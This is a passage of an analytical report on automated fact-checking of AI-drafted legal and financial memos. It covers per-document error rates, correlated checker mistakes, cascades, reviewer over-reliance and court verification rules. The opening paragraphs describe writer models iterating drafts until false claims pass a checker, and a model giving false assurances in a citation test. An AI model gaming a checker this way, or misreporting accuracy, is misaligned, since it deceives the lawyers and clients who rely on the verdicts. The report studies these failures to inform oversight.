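Ordinary code doesn't share a language model's misreadings, and persuasive wording doesn't affect it. *Maestro Order* (2026), a design for coordinating AI agents, argues that when a model does the checking, false accepts tend to rise as writers discover what it wrongly passes, whereas a deterministic check's false accepts are limited by its specification. Writers can still find gaps in that specification. The quotation checks in Nandula's test were ordinary code, yet for four of the ten models, retries significantly increased the number of wrong figures that passed.

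Another defence is to withhold the checker's reasons from the writer, so that it can't use them to adjust a false claim until it passes. But the same reasons help an honest writer. In Hall and colleagues' work on financial figures, models corrected far more of their wrong answers when told which conditions conflicted than when given a general request to try again. Withholding reasons also doesn't stop a system that receives only "pass" or "fail" from drafting until something passes.

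A firm could get most of the benefit of feedback by using one checker during drafting and a separate one only at the end. The second check keeps its value only if its rejections go to a person. If they go back to the writer for another attempt, the writer is selecting for drafts that pass both checkers, whether or not they are accurate. Errors that get past the first checker because of a blind spot will also get past the second if it has the same blind spot.

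## From errors per claim to errors per document

A lawyer who signs a memo needs to know whether the whole memo is right, and a checker's error rate per claim is only indirect evidence of that. Suppose a memo makes 200 claims and 10 of them are unsupported. On the LLM-AggreFact benchmark, the GauntletScore checker accepted 81.9% of supported claims and flagged 77.2% of unsupported ones. At those rates, it would flag about 8 of the memo's 10 unsupported claims and miss the other 2. It would also flag about 34 of the 190 supported claims. The lawyer would have about 42 flagged claims to check, and fewer than one in five would be unsupported.

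The check still helps, because 18% of the flagged claims are unsupported, compared with 1.4% of the claims that pass. But it rarely leaves the memo clean. If the checker's misses are independent, the chance that it catches all ten errors is

$$0.772^{10}\approx 7.5\%$$

To catch all ten in nine memos out of ten, a checker would have to catch about 99% of unsupported claims.

### Stricter checkers and cleaner memos

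Two of the models that Hobbs and Hinson tested alone are useful comparisons for GauntletScore, one laxer and one slightly stricter. The table applies each pair of rates to two 200-claim memos, one with 10 unsupported claims and one with 2.

| Checker | Unsupported claims | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right | Chance of catching all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lax (keeps 89.1%, catches 66.6%) | 10 | 6.7 | 3.3 | 20.7 | 24% | 1.7% |
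| GauntletScore (81.9%, 77.2%) | 10 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 34.4 | 18% | 7.5% |
| Strict (79.7%, 79.5%) | 10 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 38.6 | 17% | 10% |
| Lax | 2 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 21.6 | 6% | 44% |
| GauntletScore | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 35.8 | 4% | 60% |
| Strict | 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 40.2 | 4% | 63% |

With 10 errors in the memo, the strict checker finds 1.3 more errors than the lax one and raises 18 more false alarms, or about 14 for each extra error. If each false alarm takes five minutes to look into, finding one more error takes a little over an hour. That is worth the time for a wrong liability cap, but not for a wrong date in a background paragraph.

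The memo with 2 errors is probably closer to current practice, since fewer than 2% of the claims in Luo and colleagues' investment memos contradicted the filings. For that memo, about 24 of every 25 GauntletScore flags would be false alarms. A memo with no errors would still get 36 flags, only six fewer than the memo with ten errors. A partner therefore can't use the number of flags to decide which of two memos needs more work.

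The reason is easiest to see with odds. If a share *r* of claims is unsupported, and the checker flags a share *c* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

$$\frac{\text{right flags}}{\text{false alarms}}=\frac{r}{1-r}\times\frac{c}{f}$$

For GauntletScore, *c*/*f* is 0.772/0.181, or about 4.3, so a flag multiplies the odds that a claim is unsupported by about 4.3. When the odds start at 1 to 19, a flagged claim is still probably supported. For half the flags to be right, the checker would have to cut its false alarms from 18% of supported claims to 4% without missing any more errors.

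These estimates use rates averaged over eleven datasets, and the rates for a particular kind of text can be very different. On news summaries, GauntletScore kept 95.0% of supported claims and caught 57.9% of unsupported ones. At those rates, a memo would have only 10 false alarms but about 4 missed errors. On Wikipedia sentences, the rates were 71.2% and 92.7%, which would mean 55 false alarms and less than one missed error. Nobody knows whether a contract memo is more like the news summaries or the Wikipedia sentences, so a firm would need to label a few hundred claims from its own memos before relying on any row of the table.

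### When mistakes come in clusters

A checker's misses in one document are unlikely to be independent. If it overlooks a carve-out, it may pass every claim that ignores the carve-out. If it records revenue in the wrong unit, it will misjudge every claim about revenue.

Suppose the memos are of two kinds in equal numbers. In one kind the errors are easy and the checker catches 95% of them. In the other they are hard and it catches 59.4%. The average is still 77.2%, and the average memo still has 2.3 missed errors out of ten. What changes is how those misses are spread:

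| | Independent misses | Easy and hard memos |
|---|---|---|
| Catches all ten errors | 7.5% | 30% |
| Misses five or more | 5% | 19% |

So clustering makes both perfect and very bad results more likely. A firm that tested the checker on a few easy memos would greatly overestimate its accuracy.

Clustering across checkers does more harm because it makes the usual remedy, running a second checker, less effective. Do Rosario and Atef also counted the errors shared by the decision model Jev and GPT-6 Astra. Of the 198 unsupported claims, Jev passed 46 and Astra passed 28. If their mistakes were independent, both would have passed the same 6 or 7 claims, but they passed the same 24.

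A firm could flag every claim that either model rejects. That would catch 88% of the unsupported claims, compared with 86% for Astra alone, so adding Jev would catch only four more. The share of supported claims flagged by mistake would rise from 27% to 31%. In the 200-claim memo, the pair would miss 1.2 of the ten errors on average, compared with 0.3 if the two models' misses were independent.

### What "no false accepts" proves

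Some checkers report no false accepts at all. VeriFin, which recomputes financial figures, accepted none of 92 wrong answers in one comparison. That is a good result, but a checker with a false accept rate of 1% would also get through 92 wrong answers without a mistake 40% of the time. The highest rate *p* that is compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

$$(1-p)^{92}=0.05,\qquad p\approx 3.2\%$$

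If a test produces no false accepts, dividing 3 by the number of wrong answers tested gives an approximate upper limit on the false-accept rate. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 wrong answers with no false accepts.

A checker that passes 3.2% of wrong figures would pass at least one in 28% of memos that contain ten wrong figures each.

Combining tests gives a tighter limit. On its three sets of questions, VeriFin rejected all 324 wrong answers from Qwen3-30B and GPT-5.5, which would put the limit at 0.9% if the trials were independent. However, both models answered the same questions, and a gap in the checker that lets through one wrong answer would probably let through a similar one, so there are fewer than 324 independent trials and the limit should be higher. The limit also does not cover claims unlike those in the test, such as figures that a company defines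 for itself.

### Clearing some claims and sending on the rest

In *selective checking*, the system accepts a claim only when the evidence is strong, for example when two checkers agree with high confidence. It sends the rest to a stronger model or a person.

GauntletScore works this way in part. Its two decision models both cleared 5,911 claims, about a fifth of the benchmark, and all but 74 (98.7%) were supported. These made up 26% of all supported claims and 1.1% of all unsupported ones. In the memo with ten errors, the two models would clear about 49 claims, and those would include an error in roughly one memo in nine. Someone would still have to read the other 151 claims.

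Results from Do Rosario and Atef suggest that the agreement adds little to what one confident model could do. When they kept only Jev's most confident verdicts, these covered 35% of the claims, and 97.1% of the claims Jev passed were supported. These percentages aren't directly comparable with results from the full benchmark, which had a smaller share of unsupported claims than their sample. On the same 200-claim memo, though, Jev would clear about 43 claims, compared with 49 for the pair, with the same small risk of an error. The estimate for Jev is shaky because the published rates imply that it rests on only two false accepts, and because Do Rosario and Atef tried their thresholds on the same claims they scored.

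Even unanimity among many models is weaker evidence than it looks. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence implied the other, contradicted it or left it open. All nine agreed on 319 pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%). If their errors had been independent, unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time. The full panel got 72.0% of all 1,000 pairs right, and its best member got 71.8%. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings, because the answer counted as right was the one most of 100 annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs on which the annotators disagreed. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

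When several models check the same claim, which models are used matters more than how many, and adding another company's best model may be a poor choice. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. The small models were much less accurate, so they are more useful for flagging doubtful verdicts than for overruling them.

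### Cascades and panels

The cascade that Do Rosario and Atef tested is selective checking with a model at the second stage. Jev estimates the probability *p* that a claim is supported, and its verdict stands if the larger of *p* and 1 − *p* reaches a threshold. The remaining claims, about 30%, went to Astra. This costs about a third as much as using Astra for every claim, though choosing those claims at random worked about as well.

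Compared with Jev alone, the cascade looks worse, because it costs 61 times as much and raised balanced accuracy by 0.8 points, with an interval from −3.4 to +4.9. A perfect router, which sent on exactly the claims that Jev gets wrong, would reach 82.9% balanced accuracy for $1.60. So the two models could do much better together, but Jev's confidence doesn't identify the right claims to send. Even the perfect router would fail on 66 of the 495 test claims, because both models got those wrong.

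Anyone buying such a system should ask how the vendor chose the threshold. Do Rosario and Atef picked theirs on four-fifths of the claims, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this with many different splits. When they instead picked it on the claims they scored, balanced accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.8% and the cost fell to $1.62, although nothing about the models had changed. The best threshold also depended heavily on the split. Most often it sent on 17% of claims, but in a quarter of cases it sent on 65%. (Do Rosario founded a company that sells claim verification, and Atef works there.)

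Cascades made up entirely of decision models may do better. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) compared five such models with GPT-6 Sol on 9,852 samples and found that confidence cascades improved accuracy. The decision models matched GPT-6 Sol on some types of error but not all.

RAIM, by Onofri and Di Pietro (2026), consults a panel of small models instead. As Hobbs and Hinson describe it, RAIM combines ten open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, using logistic regression. This method learns a weight for each model's output *s*ᵢ from labelled examples and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

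$$P(\text{supported})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1s_1+\dots+b_{10}s_{10})}}$$

The weights let the system discount a model that only repeats what another contributes, which a simple vote can't do. RAIM also uses the models' outputs to test whether the panel is likely to beat its best member. On eight benchmarks, RAIM scored about 2.9 points of balanced accuracy below a leading commercial model, at about 1/64 of the price. As with Jev, the low price doesn't guarantee a low false accept rate.

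For a single memo, these savings hardly matter. At Do Rosario and Atef's prices, checking 200 claims costs about 1 cent with Jev, 58 cents with the cascade and $1.79 with Astra. Five minutes of a lawyer's time spent on one false alarm costs far more than any of these. Model prices matter to a company that checks millions of claims, but a firm with a few important documents should care about missed errors and false alarms, and could reasonably pay for the most accurate model every time.

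### How well people do the same work

Sending the remaining claims to a person assumes the person will check them correctly. The two finance students in He and colleagues' test scored only 63.6% at finding inserted errors. An experienced analyst might do better.

The number of unsupported claims in a memo depends partly on who counts them, because people with legal training also disagree about what a source supports. The two annotators who checked GANDR's legal answers disagreed on 17 of 148 claims, or 11%. At that rate they would disagree on about 23 claims in a 200-claim memo, more than twice the ten errors the checker is supposed to find. They would probably disagree less on an ordinary memo, since most of GANDR's claims had some fault.

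In Kohli's data, the annotators agreed completely on some pairs and split almost evenly among the three labels on others, so the disagreement is not random carelessness. Where informed readers split like that, a second reviewer won't find the right answer by being more careful. Rewriting the claim to stay closer to the source would be more useful.

People's mistakes overlap less than models' mistakes do. Kohli's nine models were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, while human annotators were equivalent to 5.8 by the same measure. The annotators were not lawyers and the sentences were short, but the gap is a reason to have a person, rather than a third model, look at the claims on which two models disagree.

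### Reviewers who trust the approval

A check mark beside a claim may make the reviewer read it less carefully. How much harm that does depends on three numbers: the share *c* of errors that the checker flags, the chance *a* that the reviewer confirms a flagged error, and the chance *b* that the reviewer notices an error the checker passed. Together, they find this share of the errors:

$$ca+(1-c)b$$

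Suppose a reviewer working alone finds 70% of the errors in a memo. With GauntletScore's flags, the reviewer looks harder at the flagged claims and confirms 90% of the real errors among them. If the reviewer skips everything that passed, the two together find 0.772 × 0.9, or 69%. The checker has saved a lot of reading, but the memo is no more accurate than before. If the reviewer still reads the passed claims and notices half of the errors there, the total rises to 81%. (Apart from the 77.2%, these figures are invented.)

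How far *b* falls in practice is an open question, but a firm could test it quite easily. It could give two groups of reviewers the same memo with planted errors, show only one group the checker's verdicts, and compare how many errors each group finds among those the checker passed.

The available evidence is mostly anecdotal and concerns trust in AI-written text more than trust in a checker. Colorado Politics (2026) reports on a lawyer who filed seven nonexistent citations from ChatGPT. She had asked for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument, and the model returned a plausible name with an invented holding. She wrote that the citations "seemed accurate at the time" because AI tools were sophisticated and widely used by other lawyers. Hobbs and Hinson report that they sent an AI-drafted message unchecked because it read naturally, though it credited a lawyer with an appeal he had only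 written about.

A checker could make this worse by adding a confident reason to each approval, as GPT-5 did with the false assurances in Verma's citation test. Reviewers don't always defer, though. The 24 analysts who tried FinGround reported 27 errors it had missed, but nobody knows how many they didn't notice.

False alarms have the opposite effect. A reviewer who finds that 24 of 25 flags are wrong will soon dismiss flags without opening the source, and *a* will fall as well.

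### What courts and prosecutors expect

Courts have mostly responded by putting the duty on a person. The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit, which sits in Denver, posted a rule on 20 November 2026 for filings prepared with AI. According to Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, lawyers and people who represent themselves must certify that a human has verified every cited authority and quotation. From the start of 2027, the court can respond to a violation in several ways:

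- treat the affected issue as waived;
- strike the document;
- dismiss the appeal, or affirm the decision under appeal;
- impose a fine, or order payment of some of the other side's legal fees.

Losing an issue or a whole appeal could cost a client far more than a fine would cost the lawyer.

The September proposal was more detailed. According to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026), a Ukrainian report that draws on Reuters, it would require lawyers to check that the authorities exist, the quotations are accurate, the citations and legal analysis are reliable, and the filing follows procedural and ethical rules. The report also notes that the Fifth Circuit dropped a similar plan in 2024, after lawyers objected that existing rules were enough. The Tenth Circuit's clerk agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court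 kept seeing AI-assisted ones that nobody had checked properly.

This leaves lawyers little room to check only some of a brief's citations. A program can look up every case first and help the lawyer find the bad ones sooner, but a person still has to verify the citations that passed, because the lawyer can't certify a brief on the grounds that two models gave the same result.

Other courts differ on who must do the checking. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* requires everyone who helped draft a filing to sign a certification. The filer or another human must have reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy, even if someone edited it later. The Oklahoma Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* requires verification by "a person responsible for the document", which seems to rule out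 delegating it to an outsider. Connecticut's state courts extend the duty to AI-generated evidence and threaten sanctions that could end a case, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

The Tenth Circuit Bankruptcy Appellate Panel is more forgiving. It holds parties responsible for their pleadings whether or not they used AI. If a pleading is inaccurate because of apparent AI use, the panel strikes it and gives the party 14 days to file a corrected one.

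*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a US Justice Department memorandum of 3 December 2026. The memorandum directs prosecutors to assess whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its AI systems did and of the human instructions, decisions and warnings around them. It creates no new legal duties and requires no particular way of keeping records. But it singles out "zero data retention", an arrangement in which the AI provider doesn't store prompts and outputs, and prosecutors may ask a company to justify using it.

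Law firms and banks often want such an arrangement to protect confidential documents. With it in place, they could still explain a verdict later by storing their own record of each check: the claim, the passage the checker received, the model version, the threshold, the verdict, and the name of anyone who overruled it. A firm could also use these records to measure its own rates of false accepts and false alarms, if a person rechecked a random sample of the claims that passed. In the 200-claim memo, a sample of 30 passed claims would include a missed error only about a third of the time, so finding none wouldn't show that the memo was free of errors. Across 100 similar memos, samples of that size would turn up about 43 missed errors, enough to show which kinds of claim the checker gets wrong.
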